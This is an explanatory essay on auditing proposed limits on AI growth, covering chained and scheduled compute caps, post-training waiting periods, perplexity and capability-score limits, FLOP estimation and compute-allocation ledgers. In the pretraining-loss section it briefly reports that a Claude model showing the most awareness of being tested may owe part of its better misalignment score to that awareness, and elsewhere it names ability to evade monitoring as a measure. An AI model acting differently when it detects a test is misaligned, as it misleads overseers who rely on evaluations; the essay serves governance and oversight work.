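# Compute ledgers and model lineage records for auditing limits on AI growth

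## Why a limit on growth needs a history and a fixed threshold may not

A growth-rate limit on artificial intelligence restricts how fast an AI developer's computing, or the capability of its models, may rise from one period to the next. A fixed threshold is simpler. It sets an amount of computing or capability that triggers a duty or a ban, regardless of earlier levels. Audits of growth-rate limits have no track record, but in 2026 several writers on AI policy and the chief executive of a leading AI company proposed such limits, and that company adopted a small one for itself.

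An auditor can often check compliance with a fixed threshold by establishing the size of one training run and comparing it with the number in the rule. To check compliance with a growth-rate limit, the auditor also needs the figures for earlier runs, and a mistake in those figures can change whether a company is found to comply today.

### Runs, checkpoints and parents

A current AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training run sets these weights. Chips pass data through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this many times. The usual unit for this work is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. The largest runs take more than 10^25 FLOPs.

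Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during a training run. Any checkpoint can start another run, even months later and for another purpose. The earlier model is then a parent model of the later one.

A model can also descend from another model by training on its outputs. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Synthetic data is a broader category that includes any text, code or worked solutions generated by a model and used for training. A model with this kind of parent may start from random weights and need only a modest training run, but part of its ability comes from the computation used to train the parent. An auditor could not detect that contribution from the size of the new run.

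### The two rules as formulas

Write C for the computing that went into a training run and T for the threshold. A fixed threshold is then

C ≤ T

T stands in the rule itself, so the auditor has one quantity to measure. The most direct growth-rate limit is a chained limit, which sets this period's allowance from the same company's verified figure for the last period:

C(t) ≤ g × C(t−1)

Here C(t) is the amount of computing the rule counts in period t, and g is the growth factor it allows, so g = 1.5 permits a 50% rise. Depending on the rule, C(t) could be a company's total for the year or its largest single run. A rule could also use a capability score in place of C(t).

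Both sides of the second formula depend on the company's own records. Suppose g is 1.5 and a company used 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP in the first year. If it uses its full allowance each year after that, its ceilings for the next three years are 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 × 10^25 FLOP. If the auditor wrongly accepted 1.2 × 10^25 as the first figure, the third ceiling becomes 4.05 × 10^25, even if the auditor measured everything after the first year perfectly. The error is still 20%, but it has grown from 0.2 × 10^25 to 0.675 × 10^25 FLOP.

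The two kinds of limit also create different incentives. Under a fixed threshold, a company that wants to do more computing has a reason to understate how much it does. Under a chained limit, it gains by understating this year's figure and overstating last year's. But this year's figure also sets next year's limit, so a company that hides computing now gets a smaller allowance later, unless it finds a way to add the hidden amount back. An honest company might run chips to little purpose in a quiet year, because using less would lower its next limit.

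Some fixed thresholds also need a history. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then continues from the last checkpoint a year later with another 4 × 10^24. Each run is below the threshold on its own. But if the rule counts all the compute used since the model's weights were random, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the model exceeds the threshold. To apply that rule, the auditor has to find the parent model but doesn't need the company's total compute for last year.

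### Ceilings published in advance

A scheduled limit removes that total from the calculation. The rule-maker publishes a table of ceilings by date, the same for every company, and the auditor looks up the right row. A proposal of 2023, *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, took this form. "OOM" stands for order of magnitude, a factor of ten, and 10^0.2 is about 1.58, so the target allows growth of 58% a year, or a doubling every 18 months. The table runs from 2020 to 2050 and takes 10^24 FLOP in 2022 as its anchor:

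log₁₀ C ≤ 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)

That gives 6.31 × 10^24 FLOP for 2026, 10^25 for 2027 and 3.98 × 10^29 for 2050. The largest training runs had been growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or slightly more than threefold. OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 after an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training, would not have been allowed until March 2029. The proposal was for a shared target, like the 2°C goal in climate policy, and did not specify which laws or agreements might achieve it.

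For an auditor, a scheduled limit works much like a fixed threshold, except that it rises over time. The auditor needs to know a model's date, because a model that would exceed the limit in December may be legal in January. The model's ancestry matters too. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* suggests measuring an "effective training footprint", which includes the footprint of any pre-trained model the developer started from and the combined footprints of any models the developer merged. The definition also multiplies the footprint to account for major algorithmic improvements, so an auditor would need to know which ones each developer had used. It includes no rule for distillation or synthetic data, though the paper describes its list of caveats as incomplete. As written, it would let a developer train a new model on an older model's outputs without counting any of the older model's compute, which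 could be large.

The proposal, written after GPT-4 was released, back-dates the start of its growth curve to 1 January 2022. The stated reason is that if the curve started on the day of the negotiation, anyone who wanted a looser limit would gain by delaying the talks. One reader objected in the comments that a ceiling below what companies had already reached had little chance of adoption, since everyone without a GPT-4 of their own would be agreeing to second-class status until 2029.

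I think both points are right about their own half of the problem, and a chained limit sits on the other side of each.

A chained limit starts from whatever size each company has reached, which makes it easier to agree to. But it rewards companies for growing in the months before it takes effect, and the auditor has to prove what each company's starting size was.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

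In 2026, "pacing" became the word for deliberately slowing AI down. It comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July open letter signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. These tools would be a means of limiting growth, but the letter sets no rate, ceiling or waiting time for an auditor to check.

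In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) sorts the proposals that followed into input limits, which reduce the resources going into AI development; safety gates, which developers must clear before going further; and speed limits, which allow only so much progress at a time. Growth-rate limits are a kind of speed limit.

The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy proposals about AI, responded to the letter with four options: a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing for outside customers and for safety research, a maximum level of assessed risk, and a growth-rate limit. Under the growth-rate limit, described in the group's *How to pace the US frontier*, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, "perhaps 9 months". The rule does not restrict training itself, but it slows recursive self-improvement, the loop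 in which each new model helps to build the next.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, arrived at a similar rule in two steps. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies in democratic countries to agree on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation, one of them a speed limit. The central passage, quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), proposes a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could lengthen. During that period, no company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Another of the five principles also concerns pacing, but it sets a fixed threshold with a condition attached. According to the summary in *AI* (Parekh,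 2026), it would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

Anthropic's own version is shorter. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company's commitment that for 14 days "after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment, and according to Parekh, Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security work during the wait. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic also put off the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. To check this single postponement, an auditor would need to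 show only that the run did not begin early.

Estimates suggest the waits would cause only modest delays. Lifland projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would push back the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and that a 14-day wait would push it back by about two weeks. For superintelligence, a later milestone, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found delays of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day one. They explain that researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they are not independent. Lifland's projection for the longer wait also assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland acknowledges is generous.

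### When a wait begins, and for which models

A waiting period also has a formula. If a model finishes training on day f and the wait is W days, it may be used for research from day f + W. Nearly all the difficulty is in determining f. Developers train in stages and save checkpoints throughout, so "after training" could refer to any of several days. A one-week dispute over f hardly matters when the wait is nine months, but it is half of a 14-day wait.

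annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, considers starting the clock at the first checkpoint, at the final one, or at one similar enough to the model the developer eventually deploys. The post's preferred rule replaces the finishing date with a filing date. The developer sends an auditor a hash of the checkpoint, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes, and may use that checkpoint for nothing except safety testing until X days later. X would start at 10 and might rise to 90. This is a real simplification, because the auditor holds the start date and does not have to reconstruct it. It works only for checkpoints that the developer files, however, and someone still has to look for use of the others.

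Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days. Anyone can look up a release date, but the public model may differ from the one used internally. Patel's own example pairs two Anthropic models, Mythos for internal research and Fable for the public. An auditor would again need to trace the models' ancestry to establish how closely they are related.

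Both of Amodei's versions require a wait only for models more capable than earlier ones, so the auditor needs a record of earlier capability as well as a date. If a developer could measure each checkpoint against the one just before it, a long series of small improvements might never trigger the rule. annawang chains the comparisons by measuring each model family against "the last model to complete its wait", so small improvements add up until one triggers the rule.

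elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, describe a version that rests on capability entirely: companies may do AI research only with models no more capable than those they had trained X months ago. They distinguish this from a freeze, which bars research use of any model above one chosen capability level. The freeze is a fixed threshold, and an auditor could apply it to a model with no known past.

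### A cap on the share of computing

The AI Futures Project has since put more weight on another rule. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a cap on the share of a company's computing that goes to capabilities research, which is work that makes models more capable. They model a cap of 15%, and their illustration shows such research falling from 64% of a company's computing to 19%, with most of the freed computing going to customers. The rule is R(t) ≤ s × A(t), where R(t) is the computing used for capabilities research in a period, A(t) is all the company's computing in that period, and s is the cap.

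That formula uses no data from earlier periods, so the cap does not itself limit the rate of growth. A company that doubled its chips could double its research computing and stay within the cap. An auditor would still need a complete account of the period being measured, because any research computing missing from the research column makes the share look smaller than it is. A compute ledger, kept continuously, would provide that account and also the yearly totals for a chained limit.

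| Rule | Where it appears | Growth-rate limit? | What the auditor must establish about the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | The freeze in elifland and romeo | No | Nothing, unless the rule counts parent models |
| Chained limit | None of the 2026 proposals above | Yes | The company's verified total for the last period |
| Scheduled limit | *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* | Yes | The model's date and the computing of its parents |
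| Waiting period by age | Amodei; AI Futures Project | Yes | When each model finished, and which models helped to build its successor |
| Waiting period by release | Patel | Yes | The release date, and how the public and internal models are related |
| Waiting period by capability | elifland and romeo | Yes | How capable the company's models were X months ago |
| Cap on research share | Larsen and Dean | No | Nothing before the current period |

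*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that checking a waiting period requires verified records of computing use, even though the limit concerns dates and not quantities. An auditor has to confirm that the company is not using the new model internally during the wait, and the company could be running it on chips the auditor can't see. The company might also have a model do AI research through its public service and bring the results back inside, or use another company's model for the research. Under Anthropic's exemption for safety and security work, finding the new model running on a company's chips would not be enough to show a breach, because the auditor would also have to know what the work was for.

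## Deciding what the ledger counts

A chained limit means little until the rule-maker defines what C(t) counts. That choice largely determines how strict the limit is, because the compute used in single training runs, the compute companies use for all their research, and the abilities of their models have changed at very different rates.

### One training run

Existing laws count the compute used to train a single model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training passes 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, sets its threshold at 10^26. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission, supports this measure because developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders may be able to check it without seeing proprietary information, and it tracks cost. The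 study recommends it for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given moment, but not for tracking capability over time, because better algorithms keep raising what a given amount of compute can achieve.

The purpose of a growth-rate limit is to track change over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, cites research in which better algorithms for language models had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, or multiplying it by 2.5 each year. At that pace, a chained limit with g = 1.5 would hold the recorded compute of training runs to 50% growth a year, while their effective compute could grow almost fourfold (1.5 × 2.5 ≈ 3.8).

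Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026 suggest that this gap is large in practice. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, published internal measurements of its models going back to 2023. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capability, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the post also forecasts that a developer with no limit on its research speed might stay at the frontier without a single run above 10^26 FLOP. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the computing behind Claude. Since June the company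 has proposed lowering the legal threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP.

In a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum commenter Vladimir_Nesov points out that the word "most" in the statement leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. A limit on the biggest run might still constrain those models while missing everything the company gained with smaller ones.

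### All of a company's research

Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and later stages of training all consume it. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. These figures are in dollars, not FLOP, and cover more than research, but a rule that covered only single training runs would miss most of that growth.

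Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for restricting research computing directly. The argument rests on a simple model of progress in AI software:

rate of progress ∝ L^0.55 × R^0.45

L is research labour, human or AI, and R is the computing available for research. Doubling R alone speeds up progress by 37%. If R were limited to 50% growth, computing could speed up progress by at most 20%, but growth in labour would add to that, and doubling AI labour would add 46%. So in this model, the limit slows research but does not determine its pace.

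Measuring the size of one run requires information about only one project, but checking a limit on research computing, like the cap on research share, requires a complete account of the company's chips.

### Pretraining loss

Measuring the models themselves would capture gains from better algorithms as well as from more chips. Large language models learn in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

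Pretraining loss measures how well the first stage of training went. Testers run the model on text it did not train on and record the probability, p, that it gave each actual next token. The loss is the average of −ln p. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 0.9 would have a loss of 0.11, so lower is better. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, e raised to the power of the loss.

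*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's own loss figures and argues for perplexity as a metric that developers could share. Its central passage proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone (quoted in full in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. According to 机器之心, the company's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732.

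As it stands this is a fixed threshold with a condition attached, though Pachocki hopes that successive limits will follow. To turn loss into a chained limit, the rule-maker would have to work with differences instead of ratios:

L(t) ≥ L(t−1) − d

where L(t) is the company's lowest loss in period t and d is the largest fall the rule allows.

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but names three drawbacks to using it as a limit. First, it does not capture anything that happens in reinforcement learning. The figures below, which 机器之心 takes from Kaplan's post, compare loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score.

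| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A ledger of loss would have shown almost no progress at OpenAI during the period in which reasoning models arrived.

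Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a cap would miss. It fits the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models to two variables, the base model's loss and the release date. At a constant loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3-point annual trend among the best open models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, freezing loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once a cap had pushed all effort into the later stages.

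Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse. It might change how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) falls at the end of pretraining, or train partly towards a goal other than predicting the next token, and the finished product could be as good as before. The worse loss would not itself put off customers. By contrast, a company could lower a capability score only by making its product worse or by lying.

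*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, AI Futures Project, 2026) gives a cruder example, a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite (−ln 0) wherever a Z comes next, which makes its average loss infinite too. Auditors would notice this, but to catch subtler versions they would need to read the training code and datasets, and perhaps run an extra training pass to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Some cases would remain unresolved even then, because a company may have honest reasons to change its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) or to predict several tokens at a time. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a baseline that developers could amend. They worry more about algorithms that a company discovers and holds back.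 These would leave no trace in the loss of any trained model, and could produce a sudden jump if the limit lapsed.

A chained limit is harder to game in this way than a fixed cap. If a company adds the same amount to its reported loss every year, the addition cancels when the auditor subtracts one year's figure from the next. The company gains only if it increases the distortion each year.

The third drawback is that capping pretraining could make models less safe. Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan offers results from an automated test for misaligned behaviour, in which four recent Claude models scored better as their base models grew stronger, from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest (lower is better). Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. The largest model also showed the most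 awareness that it was being tested, which could explain part of its better score.

Before any of these problems, an auditor would find that the companies' loss figures are on different scales. The first Claude model, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's scale. If that figure were misread as being on OpenAI's scale, the model would seem to have been far past the 0.68 to 0.70 window three years before OpenAI got near it. Part of the difference comes from tokenizers. Suppose that two models predict a passage equally well and the −ln p values add up to 90 for each. A tokenizer that cuts the passage into 120 tokens gives a loss of 0.75, and one that cuts it into 150 gives 0.60. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. The mismatch is fairly easy to fix. Ivanov adjusts for the tokenizer, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build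 a shared test set without much trouble. But the same problem can go unnoticed within one company's figures. Mowshowitz passes on a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o.

### A capability score

An index like the ECI measures the finished model, including the effects of reinforcement learning. It has no natural zero, so a limit of "5%" growth would be meaningless, and the rule would have to set the limit in points per year. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, so a rule meant to halve that pace would allow 7 points a year.

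The measurement error is large relative to the allowance of seven points a year. Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147.06, with a 90% interval from 145.34 to 148.51, which is more than three points wide, or nearly half the allowance. The same model scores 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the index. Test settings also matter, and Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models as the public can use them. To audit a limit on growth, the auditor would have to require the same benchmarks and settings in both years, because otherwise gains from a better testing method would be mistaken for improvements in the model.

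Loss and capability scores can also differ on whether growth is speeding up. METR, an independent evaluator, found that OpenAI's loss has been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, with no matching acceleration in its ECI scores. Kaplan proposes following several measures together. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) lists, in addition to loss, overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research.

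A compute ledger can't be built from scores, though they may be the best way to judge risk. Compute can be added up across runs, months and buildings, and an auditor can compare the total with the number of chips a company has. A loss or an ECI score applies only to one model on one test. A rule that used either would need a second set of records of the saved model, the test and the settings, so that someone could repeat the measurement.

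### Two ways to estimate FLOP

The next choice is the unit for measuring compute. Erben and colleagues describe two ways to estimate the FLOP in a training run, one from the model and one from the hardware.

The estimate from the model uses its number of parameters (the individual weights), N, and the number of tokens it trained on, D:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

For each training token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

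The estimate from the hardware is

C ≈ chips × hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second, and utilisation is the fraction of that peak it achieves in practice. Suppose the same run used 20,000 chips for 1,700 hours (about ten weeks), each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40%. The total is 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP, within 2% of the first estimate.

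Such close agreement between the two totals is reassuring only if their inputs are independent. If engineers calculate utilisation by dividing the estimate from the model by what the chips could have done at full speed, the totals must match even if that estimate is wrong. Utilisation is also the easiest input to misstate slightly. If a company reported 35% last year and 40% this year for identical work, its computing would seem to have grown by 14%.

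The estimate from the model can also be wrong if it counts parameters that are inactive for a given token. The model in the example is "dense", meaning that it uses every parameter for every token. Many large models are instead mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. If one-eighth of the 400 billion parameters were active for each token, the correct figure would be 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and using the full parameter count would overstate it eightfold.

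Number format affects the hardware side. Chips can do arithmetic on 16-bit numbers or on 8-bit ones, which is faster but less precise. Older chips do 8-bit work about twice as fast, so the example run would finish in 850 hours, and an auditor who assumed the 16-bit peak would arrive at 2.4 × 10^25, half the correct figure. Vladimir_Nesov, replying to backslashN, puts the ratio at 4.4 for Rubin, a newer Nvidia chip. The rule-maker also has to decide whether an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. If it does, a company can double its computing by switching format, without buying a chip. Changing the rule between years would mean restating the earlier figure.

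Mixed chips cause a similar error. If 5,000 of the 20,000 chips were a newer type with a peak of 2.5 × 10^15, the cluster's combined peak would be 37.5% higher than if all the chips were the older type. The newer chips might also sometimes wait for the older ones, which lowers their utilisation. So the ledger needs to record hours by chip type and number format, with a utilisation figure for each.

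Nesov's estimates show how far off an outsider can be when guessing inputs that the company could look up. The earlier guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, which gives 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP by the formula. After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov revised the inputs to perhaps 450 billion and 60, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of the earlier figure.

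### Which work belongs in the total

There is no agreed standard for what "training compute" includes, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes. Published estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run and leave out test runs and later fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. (Anthropic's "less than 10^26" is broader, since McCandlish confirmed that it includes reinforcement learning.)

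Legislators have already written rules that count compute from more than a single training run. The EU's AI Act counts the "cumulative" computing used for training, including activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have treated a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP as a separate covered model, and one with less fine-tuning as a derivative of the original. A model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain and another 4 × 10^24 to fine-tune before deployment would therefore cross the European threshold, as in the earlier example of a run continued from a checkpoint, but that amount of fine-tuning would not have created a new model under the Californian bill.

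Erben and colleagues recommend counting by default all computing that contributes directly to parameter updates in deployed models, with specific exclusions. This rule suits a threshold for one model, but it leaves out failed runs and most experiments, because no deployed model contains their updates. Experiments are where better algorithms come from. The table shows how leaving this computing out changes a growth rate, using an invented company and figures in units of 10^25 FLOP.

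| Work | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Synthetic data for the final model | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Failed runs | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Experiments | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| **Total** | **12.0** | **22.0** |

If the rule counts only the final pretraining run, the company's compute did not grow. If it counts everything that went into the deployed model (the first three rows), compute rose from 6.0 to 9.0, exactly the 50% that g = 1.5 allows. If it counts the full total, compute rose by 83% and the company broke the limit.

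The ledger also needs a rule for work discarded during reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation. Generating text requires only a model's prediction step, which takes about 2 × N × D FLOP. If the 400-billion-parameter model above writes 10 trillion tokens of worked solutions, that takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the developer keeps the best tenth and trains a model of the same size on it, using another 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP if the rejected nine-tenths count as contributing "directly" to the parameter updates, and 3.2 × 10^24 if they don't. The developer could not have found the good solutions without generating the bad ones, which is a reason to count them. If several later models train on the same solutions, the rule must also cover how to divide the generation compute among them.

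Leaving failed runs out of the ledger could omit computing that contributes to a finished model. A run that crashes may resume from a checkpoint, and an abandoned run leaves checkpoints that the company can pick up again later. Exempting failures would also give companies a reason to label runs as failures. A limit on total research computing avoids having to decide which runs failed, because it counts all the chips' work whatever the result, but this means that runs that fail through bad luck also count toward a company's limit.

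The ledger needs a rule for which company's total includes rented computing. If only the owner of the chips reports it, an AI company can grow through cloud contracts while its own total stays flat. If both companies report it, adding up totals across companies counts the same work twice. Assigning it to the company that decides what the chips run fits the purpose of the limit better than assigning it to the owner, and would cover chips that a cloud provider, investor or subsidiary holds on the AI company's behalf.

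## Recording computing as it is used

An auditor can't observe past computing directly, so the company has to record its computing as the work happens. Larsen and Dean drew up the most detailed design for such a ledger in November 2026 to support their cap on research computing. Under their design, which they call verified compute allocation disclosures, the company logs every job, sorts the jobs by purpose and publishes the totals, and an outside auditor checks them. Larsen and Dean published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail.

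### What goes into the log

The log measures computing in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Every entry gives the number of GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time window. The other fields depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | User | What the job used | Links to other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets | The AI agent that started the job; the jobs and agents it started |
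| Running models for customers | API key or login | Model, tokens, transcript | Whether the text feeds into training |
| Running models internally | API key | Model, tokens, transcript | Whether the text feeds into training; research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model, tokens, transcript | The jobs it monitors |

(An API key is a code that identifies an account when software calls a model.)

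The links matter because AI agents now start more jobs themselves than anyone could follow by hand. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August alone. With the links, an auditor who finds an odd experiment can trace it to the agent that launched it, and then to the job that launched the agent.

Auditing a growth-rate limit would require a few more fields in the log. Research entries list the code and datasets but not the model, so an auditor would have to identify the parent model by finding the starting checkpoint in the code. The scheme also doesn't log number format or utilisation, which the auditor needs to convert hours into FLOP. Transcripts are a harder problem because some customers have contracts for zero data retention, under which the AI company keeps no copy of their text. The log entry for that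 traffic holds a model name and a token count, so an auditor could see that an account used a great deal of computing but not what it was for.

### Three entries and the idle hours

Suppose a company has 1,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and 200 chips of a newer type. Larsen and Dean suggest converting all chips to one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and here each newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s. The company's log for 1 to 14 June has three entries. (A real one would have millions.)

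| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Research and development | Running a model for customers | Running a model internally |
| User | Research engineer | Customer's API key | Safety team's API key |
| Time window | 2–14 June | 1–14 June | 1–14 June |
| Chip type | Newer | H100 | H100 |
| Chip-hours | 60,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| What the job used | Training script, web text | Model A, 700 billion tokens | Model A, 350 billion tokens |
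| Links | Started by agent 12 | Not used for training | Launched no research jobs |
| H100-equivalent hours | 150,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |

The period lasts 336 hours, and for each type of chip the hours have to balance:

logged hours + idle hours = number of chips × hours in the period

H100s: 200,000 + 100,000 + 36,000 = 1,000 × 336 = 336,000

Newer chips: 60,000 + 7,200 = 200 × 336 = 67,200

The idle time is 36,000 + 2.5 × 7,200 = 54,000 H100-equivalent hours. The ledger totals 150,000 + 200,000 + 100,000 + 54,000 = 504,000 hours, which matches the 336,000 + 2.5 × 67,200 hours available.

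This check is useful only if the company measures idle time separately. If the company calculates idle time by subtraction, it can leave Entry 1 out of the log and the ledger will still balance, because idle time on the newer chips rises from 7,200 hours to 67,200. An auditor would probably wonder why the company's 200 best chips went unused for two weeks, but a missing job of 3,000 hours would attract no attention. Larsen and Dean define idle computing as chips that are off or not in use, including spares kept ready, downtime and new racks not yet running. A company that is expanding quickly can have many such racks, so a high idle figure is weak evidence that it is hiding jobs.

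The conversion ratio also affects the result. If each newer chip counted as 2 H100s, the same fleet would have 470,400 hours available, 6.7% fewer. Research would fall from 29.8% of the total to 25.5%, because in this example all the research ran on the newer chips. A company moving its research to new hardware would therefore report a smaller research share under a low ratio, and an auditor comparing two years has to apply the same ratios to both. Larsen and Dean propose that companies publish the ratios with each disclosure.

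### Sorting the jobs

The next step is to divide the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, using both AI classification and human judgment. Larsen and Dean admit that capabilities work is hard to define precisely, but they count any job that has a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models internally to support any of these.

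Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a fuller definition. They note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, and they make exceptions so that companies can spend their remaining computing on safety and outsiders keep access to the models. If the boundary proves too hard to police, they would drop the exceptions for narrow safety work, narrow product development or both. They would rather count a harmless job as capabilities work than miss one that speeds up AI progress, and they treat jobs that use little computing as negligible.

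Over-counting research computing is a safe error under a cap on research share, but it is risky under a chained limit because this year's excess raises next year's allowance. Suppose a company used 100 units of computing on research in the first year and the auditor, to be careful, also counted 20 units of borderline work. With g = 1.5, the next year's ceiling is 180 units instead of 150. If the company persuades the auditor to leave out borderline work in the second year, real research can grow by 80%. Applying the same definition in both years matters more here than choosing a strict one.

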